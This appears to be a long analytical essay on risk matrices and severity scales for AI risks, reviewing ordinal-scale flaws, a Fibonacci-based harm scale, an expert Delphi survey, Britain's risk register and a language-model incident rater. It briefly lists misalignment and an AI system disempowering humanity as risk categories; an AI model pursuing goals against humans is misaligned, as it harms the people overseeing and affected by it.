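If two risks swap ranks when their levels are renumbered in the same order, the ranking reflects the choice of numbers, because neither risk has changed. The Department of Defense avoids this problem by using numbers for severity and letters for probability, so the two ratings can't be multiplied.

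Philip Thomas, Reidar Bratvold and Eric Bickel showed how common the problem could be in *The Risk of Using Risk Matrices* (2014), a study of the oil and gas industry. According to a summary in JPT, a petroleum engineers' journal, they started with 527 papers that mentioned risk matrices and, after removing repeated examples, kept 30 that dated from 2000 or later and both recommended matrices and demonstrated one. They discuss known faults such as range compression and centering bias, people's tendency to avoid the ends of a scale. They also describe three faults that earlier critics had missed. Rankings can reverse when designers number the levels downwards instead of upwards, as with X and Y. Rankings can also change when designers move the boundaries between bands, and scores distort how far apart two risks are.

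These results are strong evidence against using the scores to rank risks. Simple scoring models can still do better than intuition, as Eight to Late's *On the limitations of scoring methods for risk analysis* (2009) notes, but only when somebody has checked their predictions against what happened, which few users of risk matrices do.

Michael Krisper's *Problems with Risk Matrices Using Ordinal Scales* (2021) goes further. It lists 24 problems, from arithmetic on level numbers to the neglect of uncertainty, and concludes that assessors should give up matrices and estimate probabilities and losses directly. An assessor who chooses "Remote" has already judged that the probability is between 1 in a million and 1 in 1,000, so writing down that range takes no more knowledge, though assessors usually object that they don't have the numbers. The range also shows uncertainty that a single priority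 would hide. The five probabilities of extinction considered earlier, from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 10 million, would give three different priorities in the military matrix.

### Why people keep using them

Defenders of matrices mostly accept the mathematics and argue that the critics expect too much of the tool. Julian Talbot (2018), a risk consultant, values matrices for keeping a workshop on track, presenting complex information concisely and getting people to talk. He thinks the discussion is sometimes more useful than the rating. This seems right for a team that has never compared its hazards before. If an engineer rates a hazard Negligible and a lawyer rates it Critical, they will probably discover that the engineer was thinking of repair costs and the lawyer of discrimination claims. A team could have the same discussion about a list of estimated losses, but fewer people might join in.

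A stronger defence of risk matrices is that teams can use them for screening. If a matrix satisfies weak consistency, a team can act on the red risks, set aside the green ones and estimate the others more carefully, even though the order within each colour is unreliable. This works for a list of several hundred ordinary hazards, many of which turn out to be green. It doesn't help with the four AI cases, because three are High, the fourth is Serious, and all of them need the careful estimate anyway.

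The safety researcher Nijs Jan Duijm took a middle position in *Recommendations on the Use and Design of Risk Matrices* (2015). He answered many of the objections with advice on better design and favoured plotting risks on a diagram with continuous axes where possible. There, the 9% and 11% risks from the earlier example would appear at almost the same height but far apart in severity, making it clear which risk is larger. The diagram still needs an estimate for every risk, and plotting an estimate as a point can make it look more certain than it is. Drawing a bar or a cloud instead helps show the uncertainty.

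Duijm also warned about adding risks together, a problem that redesigning the matrix doesn't solve. Suppose a system has ten independent faults, each with a 1 in 2,000 chance of killing someone. Each fault's probability is Remote, so its risk is rated Serious. The chance that at least one of them kills someone is about 1 in 200, which is Occasional, so the risk of the whole system is High. A company that splits its hazards finely enough can keep each one below the level that requires a senior official's review. Somebody therefore has to rate the total as well, as with the pandemic risk from many separate models.

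*Warnings based on risk matrices* (Taggart and Wilke, 2025), from Australia's Bureau of Meteorology, derives warning levels from probabilistic forecasts of a hazard's severity and provides a consistent method for evaluating the warnings. This answers the complaint that nobody checks whether risk matrices work, but the method needs many events to check against. Fraud would supply enough of them, as storms do, but a matrix for AI-assisted pandemics might never be tested before it was needed.

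### Logarithmic axes

The most promising fix is to make each band cover the same ratio instead of the same amount, as E. S. Levine argued in *Improving Risk Matrices* (2012). On a logarithmic axis, the step from $1 million to $10 million is as long as the step from $10 million to $100 million. When both axes are logarithmic, risks with the same expected loss lie on a straight diagonal instead of a curve, because log(*pL*) = log *p* + log *L*, where *p* is the probability and *L* the loss. Diagonal steps of coloured cells can follow that line fairly closely.

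If each band covers a factor of ten and is numbered by the power of ten at its lower end, the sum of two level numbers is also meaningful, though their product still isn't. A loss of $1 billion to $10 billion is then level 9, and a probability of 1% to 10% is level −2. Their sum, 7, means that the expected loss is at least 10⁷ dollars, or $10 million, and less than $1 billion.

This works well for the extreme cases. The pandemic has a severity level of 6 (5 million deaths) and a probability level of −3, which sum to 3. Extinction has a severity level of 9 and a probability level of −4, which sum to 5. Extinction therefore ranks above the pandemic, as it does by expected deaths, whereas the military matrix ranked it lower. A low probability also no longer forces a risk into the lowest priority, as it did under Cox's conditions on axes that start at zero, because a logarithmic axis never reaches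 zero and each band can have a definite lower limit. An open-ended band such as "less than 1 in a million" brings the problem back.

The new axes still use bands, however, so some range compression remains. In the example of the two large losses, the 9% chance of losing $9 billion has levels −2 and 9, and the 11% chance of losing $110 million has levels −1 and 8, so both sums are 7. The new axes have replaced a wrong ranking with a tie, even though the expected losses differ by a factor of 67. Since each sum covers a hundredfold range of expected loss, a higher sum guarantees a larger risk only if it is higher by at least two.

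Narrower bands would separate this pair. If each band covered a factor of about 3.2 instead of ten, the larger risk would score two steps higher, and the order would be certain. But the assessor would have to estimate each probability to within a factor of 3.2, which is reasonable for the fraud but unrealistic for extinction, where the range considered earlier covers a factor of 10,000.

The military standard is already close to logarithmic. Most of its boundaries differ by a factor of ten, and the main exception is Remote, which covers a factor of 1,000. Splitting Remote into three bands and adding severity categories above $10 million would remove much of the compression. The designers would then have to decide whether ten deaths should count the same as a $100 million loss. The present matrix doesn't require that decision because one death and a $10 million loss both qualify for the top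 category.

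## Severity scales that reach from a small loss to extinction

The military matrix puts all four invented cases in its top severity category because its designers had vehicles and weapons in mind. A severity scale for AI has to reach from the $2,000 that one rejected applicant loses to the deaths of 8 billion people. Deaths alone, from one to 8 billion, span almost ten factors of ten. Covering that range takes ten levels if each spans a factor of ten, or five if each spans a factor of nearly 100. Two recent scales for AI have six and five levels, and their designers gave up precision in different places.

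### Six levels from the Fibonacci sequence

*Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues, 2025) proposes six "harm severity levels". Probabilistic risk assessment comes from industries such as nuclear power and spaceflight, where engineers trace the chains of events that could lead to an accident and estimate each chain's likelihood and harm. AI developers have few past disasters to count, so Wisakanto and colleagues ask assessors for broad bands of severity and likelihood instead of exact figures.

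The boundaries between the severity levels come from the Fibonacci sequence, in which each number is the sum of the two before it: 1, 1, 2, 3, 5, 8, 13, 21, 34, 55 and so on. The first level ends at the eighth number, 21 deaths. Multiplying by the ninth number gives the end of the second level, multiplying again by the tenth gives the end of the third, and so on:

H(n) = F(8) × F(9) × … × F(n + 7)

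Here F(k) is the kth Fibonacci number and H(n) is the upper end of level n, in deaths, before rounding.

| Level | Latest factor | Upper end by the formula | Published minimum | Some reference events |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Marginal but non-trivial | 21 | 21 | 1 death | A bad multi-car crash; a $20 million theft |
| 2. Tragic | 34 | 714 | 20 deaths | A plane crash; a $500 million scam |
| 3. Severe | 55 | 39,270 | 700 deaths | The September 11 attacks; Hurricane Katrina |
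| 4. Devastating | 89 | 3,495,030 | 40,000 deaths | The Iraq War; Brexit |
| 5. Extreme | 144 | About 503 million | 3.5 million deaths | The Second World War; a pandemic worse than Covid-19 |
| 6. Globally catastrophic | 233 | About 117 billion | 500 million deaths | A third world war; an Ebola pandemic with a long incubation period |

The published minimums match the formula, since each is the rounded upper end of the level below. The sixth value is almost 15 times the human population, so in practice Level 6 runs from 500 million deaths to everyone alive, a factor of 16. That makes it the narrowest level, although it has the largest factor in the formula.

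Wisakanto and colleagues chose widening levels because the effects of AI can cascade through connected systems, from a local incident to a global disaster. This is a good reason for a scale to reach very high, but not for its levels to widen, since six levels that each covered a factor of about 45 would also stretch from one death to 8 billion. With the Fibonacci levels, 15 and 30 deaths fall on different levels, while 5 million and 400 million share level 5. An assessor could defend this by arguing that estimates of the largest disasters are the least precise.

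Because the severity levels have uneven widths, adding the severity and likelihood numbers is also an unreliable way to compare risks, although it can work on a matrix with logarithmic axes. Wisakanto and colleagues use likelihood levels that each cover a factor of ten. The pandemic in case C has severity level 5 and likelihood level 6, while extinction has severity level 6 and likelihood level 5. Both sums are 11, but extinction has 160 times as many expected deaths. Wisakanto and colleagues provide a lookup table of combined risk levels, from 0 to 9.

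### Deaths, dollars and jobs

Many harms kill nobody, so Wisakanto and colleagues convert the death thresholds into money and unemployment. One death corresponds to $10 million of damage, or to 300 people out of work for a year or more, which makes each lost job equivalent to about $33,000 of damage. Level 2 begins at 20 deaths, $200 million or 6,000 unemployed, and level 3 at 700 deaths, $7 billion or about 200,000 unemployed.

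Three entries in the published table break this pattern.

| Entry | Published figure | Figure at the usual rate |
|---|---|---|
| Level 4, damage | $40 billion | $400 billion |
| Level 5, unemployment | 15,000 people | About 1 billion people |
| Level 6, damage | $400 trillion | $5,000 trillion |

The first two figures look like misprints. Wisakanto and colleagues elsewhere give $500 billion of losses as an example of level 4, which fits a minimum of $400 billion, and 15,000 unemployed is fewer than level 3 requires. The third figure may be deliberate, because $5,000 trillion is several times the world's total wealth and no disaster could destroy that much. An assessor using the table as printed would rate a $50 billion loss "Devastating", but at the usual rate it would be only "Severe".

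Other rows describe the levels in words. Level 1 includes large protests that disrupt the economy, a diplomatic dispute that leads to small trade sanctions, and the destruction of 1,000 acres of old-growth forest. Level 6 includes nuclear war between major powers and the collapse of civilisation. A separate table gives AI examples. At level 1, a system that combines knowledge from different fields might help criminals invent a scam that steals about $20 million. At level 3, a system's skill at planning might help attackers mount a massive assault on critical infrastructure. In another level 3 example, large-scale manipulation of information during an emergency causes thousands of casualties. At level 6, a system disempowers humanity.

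Such examples are easier to picture than a number, but some are hard to check against the numbers. In one level 2 example, a sizeable group of people come to depend on an AI system and lose much of their knowledge. It is unclear how anyone could show that this is at least as bad as 20 deaths but not as bad as 700.

Reference events can also conflict with the thresholds. The pandemic in case C kills 5 million people, which is above the threshold for level 5. But the reference event for that level is a pandemic *worse* than Covid-19, which killed more than 7 million people by official counts alone. An assessor who uses the threshold would choose level 5, while one who uses the reference event would choose level 4. The threshold should take priority because assessors are more likely to apply it consistently.

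The scale leaves out many harms at the lower end. Its lowest level, "Marginal but non-trivial", requires a death, $10 million of damage or something comparable, and no row covers discrimination or privacy. The biased filter in case A gets a rating only because the applicants' losses add up to $40 million, which puts it on level 1 with the multi-car crash. A filter a tenth of the size would cost its victims $4 million a year and get no rating, although a hundred such filters together would reach level 2. The cut-off is reasonable for a method that assesses risks to society as a whole, provided someone also adds up the small harms.

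### From a list of harms to a five-level scale

The severity scale that Saeri and colleagues used in their expert survey began as a list of kinds of harm, the AI Harm Framework, which Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) published in 2023. The framework separates tangible harm, which people can observe and verify, from intangible harm, which they can't observe directly or which has no physical effect. CSET noted that data on tangible harm are more consistent and easier to analyse. It left grading harms by severity and spread to future versions.

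*Scalable AI Incident Classification* (Mylius, 2025) describes a scale for grading the severity of AI harms. Mylius wanted a language model to rate the many reports in the AI Incident Database, so he added measurable criteria to ten harm categories based on CSET's work. He said he was not claiming that a level meant the same amount of harm in every category. The current version, in MIT's *AI Incident Tracker*, has 13 categories, adding psychological harm, epistemic harm (damage to people's knowledge and beliefs) and child sexual exploitation.

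Saeri and colleagues' survey covered ten kinds of harm. Five are physical or financial: injury and death, financial loss, and damage to infrastructure, property and the environment. The other five are toxic or malicious content, differential treatment (such as discrimination), breaches of human and civil rights, harm to democratic norms, and loss of privacy. The anchors for four of the ten show how the scale works.

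| Level | Physical harm | Financial loss | Differential treatment | Democratic norms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Negligible | At most minor injuries | Below $10,000 | At most noticeable bias | At most minor violations, such as slight irregularities |
| 2. Minor | Moderate to severe injuries, no deaths | $10,000 to $1 million | Clear to systemic discrimination | Election interference and widespread misinformation |
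| 3. Substantial | 1 to 99 casualties | $1 million to $100 million | Widespread to institutionalised discrimination | Systematic voter suppression; undermined institutions |
| 4. Severe | Mass casualties, up to 1 million deaths | $100 million to $10 billion | Systemic oppression to apartheid-like conditions | Breakdown of institutions and authoritarian takeover |
| 5. Catastrophic | More than 1 million deaths, or a threat to humanity's existence | $100 billion to over $10 trillion | Systemic oppression across the world | Global democratic collapse or permanent authoritarian rule |

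This scale starts far lower than the Fibonacci levels and can include discrimination and harm to elections. Even a single applicant's loss of $2,000 has a level, Negligible.

The verbal anchors are harder to apply than the monetary ones. "Systemic" discrimination is Minor and "widespread" discrimination is Substantial, yet a filter that many employers share could be both. Under the anchors for human and civil rights, Substantial covers violations that affect thousands of people, and Severe covers those that affect hundreds of thousands or millions. The filter has 20,000 victims, so Substantial fits better.

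Even the column for physical harm is ambiguous. "Casualties" usually includes injured people. If a fleet of driverless buses injured 150 passengers and killed none, an assessor could rate the accident Minor because nobody died, or Severe because it caused more than 99 casualties. Separate limits for deaths and injuries would remove the problem.

When a risk could cause several kinds of harm, the experts had to use the highest level that applied, according to MIT FutureTech, the research group behind the survey. The biased filter is Substantial for its financial cost and for its effect on rights, and either Minor or Substantial for discrimination, so its overall level is Substantial. An assessor who picks the highest level across ten columns has to assume that each level is roughly equivalent from one column to the next. Mylius had avoided this assumption by comparing levels only within one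 category.

### The gap below $100 billion

In a draft of the survey, a catastrophic financial loss began at $10 billion. Saeri and colleagues tested the draft on six experts, who explained their reasoning aloud as they filled it in and found this threshold too low. By existing estimates, cybercrime already does more damage than that every year, so the top level would have included losses that the world already withstands. Researchers who study global catastrophic risk also tend to set the minimum at $100 billion or more. Saeri and colleagues therefore raised the threshold to $100 billion, but they left the upper end of Severe at $10 billion, so a loss of $50 billion doesn't fit any level. The column for property damage has the same gap.

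Saeri and colleagues acknowledge this but decided against adding a level because it would have made the survey more demanding without a matching gain in precision. They could instead have closed the gap by extending Severe to $100 billion. Severe would then have covered a factor of 1,000 for money, still much less than the factor of 10,000 it covers for deaths.

The gap affects case B, one of the invented cases. Its fraud costs $15 billion over the five years the experts had to consider, which is too much for Severe and too little for Catastrophic. The table of anchors also doesn't state what period the amounts cover. Some experts spread the $100 billion over the five years and treated $20 billion a year as catastrophic, and one argued that AI scams already exceeded that. An expert who read the $100 billion as a yearly amount would need five times as much fraud to choose the same level.

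### Where the four cases fall

On the two scales, the cases receive the following levels.

| Case | Wisakanto and colleagues, one year | Saeri and colleagues, one year | Saeri and colleagues, five years |
|---|---|---|---|
| A. Biased filter | 1. Marginal but non-trivial | 3. Substantial | 4. Severe |
| B. Fraud | 2. Tragic | 4. Severe | None |
| C. Pandemic | 5. Extreme | 5. Catastrophic | 5. Catastrophic |
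| D. Extinction | 6. Globally catastrophic | 5. Catastrophic | 5. Catastrophic |

The six-level scale puts each of the four cases at a different level. On the five-level scale, the pandemic and extinction share the top level, although extinction would kill 1,600 times as many people. That level runs from 1 million deaths to 8 billion, a factor of 8,000. If an expert gives a risk a 20% chance of catastrophic harm, that could be almost entirely the chance of losses just above $100 billion or almost entirely the chance of extinction. A government that wants to know the chance of extinction has to ask about it separately.

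The scale has so little detail at the top partly because Mylius needed it to rate single incidents. Many of these do little harm, so it was useful to distinguish a $5,000 loss from a $500,000 loss. Saeri and colleagues applied the levels to whole categories of risk over five years, and few of these could stay below $1 million and cause no deaths. One expert put negligible and minor harm from disinformation at only 0.1%, because AI-assisted disinformation in the war between Russia and Ukraine had already led to deaths. For this survey, one level for everything below $1 million would probably have been enough, and the spare level could have separated a pandemic from extinction.

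Five levels can separate the four cases if each level spans the same ratio. Wisakanto and colleagues value a death at $10 million, and at that rate 8 billion deaths are almost 14 factors of ten above a $2,000 loss. Dividing that range into five equal ratios makes the top of each level about 525 times its bottom.

| Level | Range in money | Roughly equivalent deaths | Cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $2,000 to $1 million | None | One rejected applicant |
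| 2 | $1 million to $550 million | Up to 55 | A. Biased filter |
| 3 | $550 million to $290 billion | 55 to 29,000 | B. Fraud |
| 4 | $290 billion to $150 trillion | 29,000 to 15 million | C. Pandemic |
| 5 | Above $150 trillion | More than 15 million | D. Extinction |

The scale has no gaps, and no two of the cases share a level. But an accident that kills one person gets the same level as one that kills 50, which would make the scale useless to a transport regulator. The scale also depends on an exchange rate between money and lives, which is only implicit in Saeri and colleagues' anchors. Designers with only five levels have to choose which distinctions their users don't need.

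### Britain's register of national risks

Governments face a similar problem when they prepare for floods, cyberattacks and wars. The UK Government's *National Risk Register 2026* (2026) is the public version of its internal assessment of the most serious risks to the country. Officials rate impact from 1 (Minor) to 5 (Catastrophic) and plot it against likelihood. The register covers 87 separate risks and 8 linked scenarios, according to the government's companion document, *A Guide to the 2026 National Risk Register* (2026).

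The officials consider seven kinds of impact: human welfare, essential services, the economy, behaviour, security, the international order and the environment. The most severe of these determines the score. In 2026, for example, they raised a failure of the water supply to level 5 after further analysis showed that it would disrupt essential services much more than they had expected. It now has the same impact score as a pandemic in which up to half the population falls ill.

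Rating an event by its most severe impact keeps mild effects from hiding a grave one. Suppose an event scored 5 for essential services and 1 for everything else. The average would be about 1.6, between Minor and Limited, even though millions of people might have no water. But an event that scored 5 on all seven dimensions would get the same rating as this one. An event that scored 4 on all seven would rank below both, which is hard to defend if the first event does almost no harm outside one sector.

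The register also limits how bad a scenario can be. Officials assess a "reasonable worst-case scenario", the worst plausible version of a risk after excluding highly unlikely extremes. This makes planning practical, because a hospital can prepare for a bad pandemic but not for human extinction. The exclusion would also probably keep extinction, at 1 in 10,000 a year, off the matrix.

The matrix leaves out slow harms for a different reason. The UK Government separates acute risks, which have a beginning and an end and call for an emergency response, from chronic risks, which gradually wear down the economy, security or people's way of life. It counts the evolving impact of AI as chronic, along with climate change and resistance to antibiotics and similar drugs. In the 2023 edition, it said it left out chronic risks to make the register as useful as possible to emergency planners. It assessed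 26 of them in its *Chronic risks analysis* (2025).

This separation makes methodological sense. Officials can estimate the chance that a flood will happen within five years, but climate change is already happening, as are many of the effects of AI. Most chronic risks would therefore fall into the highest likelihood band on the register's matrix, and readers would learn little from their position. A worst-case scenario for a single event also describes chronic risks poorly, because much of their harm comes from many small events.

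AI still affects the register through acute risks. Departments have to show how chronic risks contribute to emergencies, and the UK Government gives the example of attackers who use AI to automate cyberattacks. An AI-assisted attack on a power station would therefore appear in the register as a cyberattack, and the pandemic in case C as a pandemic. Fraud has its own entry in the *Chronic Risks Analysis*. The biased filter is too small for a separate entry, but it could form part of the chronic risk from AI.

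Separating the two groups means officials use different methods for each, so a minister can't tell from the ratings whether the fraud in case B is worse than a flood. MIT's tracker rates one incident at a time, so it misses harms that build up across many events, such as the loss of jobs to automation.

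## What experts and classifiers report when they use these scales

Saeri and colleagues asked experts to forecast the harm from each risk over the next five years on the five-level scale from Negligible to Catastrophic. MIT has a language model rate past incidents on a version of the scale that covers 13 kinds of harm.

### The Delphi study

Saeri and colleagues ran their survey in three rounds, in September, October and November 2025. The 272 experts came from 37 countries, though mostly from Europe and North America. Each had worked on AI risk for at least two years or had made at least three substantial contributions to research on it. They could revise their answers in the second and third rounds, and 214 of them completed all three.

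For each risk, experts spread 100 points over the five levels to show how likely they thought each level of harm was by 2030. Twenty points on Catastrophic, for example, meant a 20% chance of harm at that level. The experts did this for two scenarios. Organisations and governments take no further measures against AI risks under "business as usual", but make cost-effective efforts under "pragmatic mitigations". Saeri and colleagues deliberately kept the second description short, and acknowledge that experts may have imagined different policies.

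The experts rated only the risks they said they knew about, so the number of raters ranged from 34 for environmental harm to 163 for AI systems whose decisions nobody can explain. This keeps people from guessing about unfamiliar fields, but it also means different groups rated different risks. If specialists in weapons are naturally more pessimistic than specialists in discrimination, weapons will look worse for that reason alone.

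### What the experts expected

Under business as usual, on average the experts gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10% chance of catastrophe by 2030. Even with pragmatic mitigations, they gave all 24 at least a 5% chance. The table shows the five risks with the highest mean levels, followed by misalignment (AI systems that pursue goals in conflict with human ones) and three everyday risks.

| Risk | Experts in the field | Mean level, business as usual | Chance of catastrophe, business as usual (95% interval) | Chance of catastrophe, with mitigations |
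|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | 120 | 3.49 | 21.5% (16.9–26.4) | 12% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 84 | 3.49 | 21.0% (15.1–27.5) | 12% |
| Competitive dynamics | 68 | 3.49 | 16.6% (12.0–21.6) | 7% |
| Power centralisation | 80 | 3.47 | 18.0% (12.1–24.8) | 11% |
| False information | 71 | 3.44 | 12.8% (8.9–18.1) | 5–10% |
| Misalignment | 125 | At most 3.44 | About 17% | 9% |
| Discrimination; toxic content; unequal performance across groups | 100; 58; 89 | At most 3.44 each | At least 5% each | 5–10% each |

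The ranges in the last column follow from two results. No risk fell below 5% with mitigations, and only five stayed above 10%: the three in the table, environmental harm (12%), and inequality and unemployment (11%). By the experts' estimates, then, weapons and cyberattacks were at most 2.4 times as likely as toxic content to cause a catastrophe with mitigations, and misalignment was at most 1.8 times as likely.

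The difference between everyday and extreme risks is surprisingly small, and the experts' comments explain some of it. One expert on discrimination expected biased decisions in hiring, insurance and lending to cost more than $2 billion a year, or $10 billion over five years, which is the top of Severe. An expert on unequal performance described a formula that overestimates kidney function in some groups of patients, so fewer of them receive transplants. This might cause dozens to hundreds of deaths a year, which could also be Severe. The expert asked whether to count all these deaths or only those that a realistic alternative to the formula would have prevented. The survey left this open, and the answer could change a rating by a whole level.

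Some experts counted harm that AI had only contributed to. One who rated false information suggested that a single AI-generated post about a country's trade balance could lead to tariffs worth trillions of dollars. Another who rated the loss of a shared picture of reality included trade wars and the war in Ukraine. An assessor who attributes the whole cost of a trade war to AI will easily reach $100 billion, but one who attributes only 1% of it may not.

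### Overreliance and other concerns

The experts also chose the three risks that most concerned them for the next five years, this time from the full list of 24. The most common choice was weapons and cyberattacks (26.8% of experts), followed by power centralisation (23.5%), disinformation and influence (22.1%), and dangerous capabilities and loss of consensus reality (21.6% each).

Overreliance on AI, which includes emotional dependence on chatbots and trusting them in a medical emergency, ranked eighth in concern but 20th in mean severity. Saeri and colleagues suggest that risks outside people's own fields may stand out more, or that the experts worried about things the severity scale doesn't capture. The second explanation is plausible because none of the survey's ten kinds of harm is psychological, so an expert who feared that millions of people would become lonelier had no obvious place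 to record it.

Harm to AI systems themselves had no category either. The experts were told to adapt the human rights category, and several said their ratings reflected confusion about the question. Saeri and colleagues therefore left this risk out of their main charts and warn readers not to take its low ratings as a sign that it is unimportant.

### Adding up overlapping risks

Saeri and colleagues warn against concluding from 18 risks with a 10% chance each that some catastrophe is almost certain, because the risks are probably correlated and the researchers did not ask for a joint probability. If the risks were independent, the chance of at least one would be 1 − 0.9¹⁸, or about 85%.

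The risks also overlap. The pandemic in case C would count under both weapons use and dangerous capabilities. It would also count under competitive dynamics if a developer had rushed the model's release to beat a rival, and under governance failure if regulators had failed to stop the release. These last two are conditions that make harm more likely, and the survey rates them alongside the harms they lead to. If every catastrophe came under all 18 headings, the overall chance of a catastrophe could be as low as 21.5%, the highest figure for any one risk.

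The expected number of risks that lead to catastrophe is the sum of their probabilities, even if the risks are correlated. The experts put eighteen risks at 10% or more and six at 5% or more, which adds up to at least 2.1. If business as usual continued and the experts were right on average, about two or more of the 24 risks should lead to catastrophe by 2030. One event could account for several of them, so a period without any catastrophe would still be possible, but it would be evidence against the estimates.

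### Why the means are nearly equal

MIT FutureTech's *Severity × Likelihood*, a page of the survey's online dashboard, explains how to calculate the mean level. In its example, a risk has a 20% chance of Negligible harm, 30% of Minor, 30% of Substantial, 15% of Severe and 5% of Catastrophic. Multiplying each probability by its level's number, from 1 to 5, and adding the results gives a mean of 2.55.

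MIT FutureTech calls this mean "expected severity" and plots it against the chance of Substantial harm or worse, which is 50% in the example. The plot resembles a risk matrix, but both axes come from the same five probabilities rather than from separate measures of severity and probability. An expert who moves points from Minor to Substantial therefore raises both values.

The five highest means range from 3.44 to 3.49, a difference an expert could produce by moving five of the 100 points up one level. Pragmatic mitigations lowered the means by 0.36 to 0.53, at least seven times that difference, so the order within the top five deserves little weight.

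A larger problem is that the mean, like any average of level numbers, treats the levels as equally far apart. Two invented answers show how much the mean can hide. The expected loss in the last column uses the lower end of each level's range for financial loss.

| Answer | Negligible | Minor | Substantial | Severe | Catastrophic | Mean | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 6% | 14% | 25% | 35% | 20% | 3.49 | $20 billion |
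| Y | 0% | 0% | 51% | 49% | 0% | 3.49 | $50 million |

Both answers match the highest mean in the survey, but the expected loss for X is about 400 times that for Y, almost all of it from X's 20% chance of catastrophe. Real answers can differ in the same way. One expert described giving discrimination 70 points for Substantial and 30 for Severe, for a mean of 3.3 and no chance of catastrophe.

The probability of catastrophe is therefore more useful than the mean. It separates weapons and cyberattacks (21.0%) from competitive dynamics (16.6%), although their means are equal. But their 95% intervals overlap widely, and the intervals show only how much the average might change with a different sample of similar experts, not how far it is from the truth.

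Averaging across experts also hides disagreement. If 45 out of 50 experts thought a catastrophe impossible and five gave it a 50% chance, the panel's average would be 5%, an estimate that none of them gave. Saeri and colleagues found that the experts disagreed most about the probability of catastrophic outcomes, especially for risks without historical precedents, such as misalignment.

### Spreading points over the levels offered

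People tend to spread probability over whatever categories a questionnaire offers. Craig Fox and Robert Clemen called this partition dependence in *Subjective Probability Assessment in Decision Analysis* (2005). They proposed that people start by giving every category an equal share and then adjust too little for what they know. In their experiments, people who knew more about the subject showed less of the bias, but even leading experts in decision analysis showed some.

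With five levels, an equal share is 20%. A simple model treats each reported probability as a mixture of the equal share and the expert's real belief:

*r* = *w*/*n* + (1 − *w*)*b*

Here *r* is the reported probability, *b* the belief, *n* the number of levels and *w* the weight on the equal share. If *w* is 25%, an expert who believed that toxic content could not cause a catastrophe would still report a 5% probability, the lowest that any of the 24 risks could have received in the survey. The same weight would affect other answers differently.

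| Reported chance of catastrophe | Belief behind it, if *w* is 25% |
|---|---|
| 21.5% | 22.0% |
| 12.8% | 10.4% |
| 10% | 6.7% |
| 5% | 0% |

Partition dependence could therefore inflate the top level, but only for risks where experts actually believe the probability is below 20%. It can't explain the figures for dangerous capabilities and for weapons, which are slightly above an equal share. It would mainly make unlikely catastrophes look more like likely ones. The small difference between toxic content and weapons fits this pattern, although broad definitions of harm could also produce it.

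The distortion would be much greater for the invented cases. Over five years, the pandemic in case C has about a 0.5% chance of happening, and extinction in case D has about a 0.05% chance. An expert who put only 10% weight on the equal share would report 2.45% and 2.05%. The pandemic would then appear only 1.2 times as likely as extinction, although it is ten times as likely.

Changing the scale could change the result. If its designers merged the two lowest levels and split the top level into extinction and other catastrophes, an equal spread across the five levels would put 40% on catastrophe instead of 20%. A scale for AI otherwise needs extra levels at the top, but this is a reason to be careful with them.

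Every expert in the survey saw the same five levels, so researchers can't tell from its data how strong the effect was. They could measure it by randomly giving half of a panel a scale with a divided top level. If that half gave more points in total to catastrophe, the difference would be due to the scale. They could also ask experts how likely any catastrophe is before asking how bad it would be.

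### Comparison with forecasting tournaments

The survey's probabilities are far higher than those from the 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, in which forecasters and specialists tried to change one another's minds. Saeri and colleagues report that tournament estimates for an AI catastrophe by 2030 ranged from 0.01% to 0.35%. Their survey's figure for dangerous capabilities is about 60 times the top of that range.

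The two figures describe different events. A catastrophe in the tournament meant at least 800 million deaths. In the survey, it meant more than 1 million deaths, though a loss of $100 billion or the permanent end of democracy could also qualify. Both estimates could be right. If one in 60 of the catastrophes the survey's experts had in mind killed at least 800 million people, their 21.5% estimate would imply a probability of about 0.35% for the tournament's kind of catastrophe. The tournament also took place before ChatGPT was released, so its participants knew much less about what AI could do.

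Saeri and colleagues say their results broadly agree with forecasting platforms "within an order of magnitude". They cite a question on Metaculus, a forecasting website, about whether AI will cause 1,000 deaths or a $200 billion loss. That event requires far fewer deaths than a catastrophe in the survey but twice the financial loss. Agreement within a factor of ten is also a weak test, because any probability from about 2% to 100% is within a factor of ten of 21.5%.

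The choice of respondents may matter as much as the threshold. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that specialists often give extreme events much higher probabilities than people with a record of accurate forecasting do. People who volunteer for a survey about AI risk may also be more worried than their colleagues. But a good general forecaster may know too little to distinguish between 24 technical risks, which is why the survey used specialists.

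*Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence*, the MIT AI Risk Initiative's public summary, says that most established frameworks would call a 10% chance of catastrophe over five years "intolerable". The paper cites guidelines for American dams as examples. Engineers can inspect a dam and study the failures of similar ones, but Saeri and colleagues describe their own figures as summaries of expert belief, not calibrated frequencies. They add that 10% is only a reference level and that small changes to the scale could move some risks across it.

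These caveats weaken the claim that exactly 18 risks are intolerable, but there is still a case for acting on the highest ones. If the estimate for dangerous capabilities were ten times too high, the chance would still be about 2% over five years. That is a lot for an event that might kill more than a million people, though it is much less alarming if most of the probability is for losses just above $100 billion.

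The survey also had no questions about which measures would work or what they would cost, so its ratings don't guide spending any better than the priorities in a risk matrix do. The chance of catastrophe from competitive dynamics fell by about 10 percentage points in the mitigation scenario, but a risk that starts higher can fall by more points.

### A language model as rater

The AI Incident Tracker rates reported incidents instead of forecasting harms. According to MIT, it covers 1,600 incidents from the AI Incident Database. A system built by the company Arcola AI passes the reports to a language model, which classifies each incident by risk, cause, kind of harm and severity. Whenever the scale changes, a model can rate the whole collection again, a task that would take human raters months.

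The accuracy of the ratings is unknown. MIT has used spot-checks to find mistakes and improve the tool, but it says that it hasn't completed a systematic validation study and that users should treat patterns in the data as indicative. A language model may also repeat the same mistake across similar reports, such as counting injured people as deaths, and these errors wouldn't cancel out in a large sample.

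A validation study would need to compare the model with several people, because human raters disagree too. *AI Harmonics* (Vei, Giudici and colleagues, 2025) cites research in which curators of the AI Incident Database often gave the same incident different severity ratings, partly because the reports were incomplete. If two people agree on 70% of incidents, we shouldn't expect a model to agree with either much more often.

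The overall rate of agreement can also be misleading. If 80% of incidents belong at one low level, a program that gave every incident that level would agree with a perfect rater 80% of the time but miss every serious case. So researchers would have to report agreement separately for each level, especially for the rare incidents at the top.

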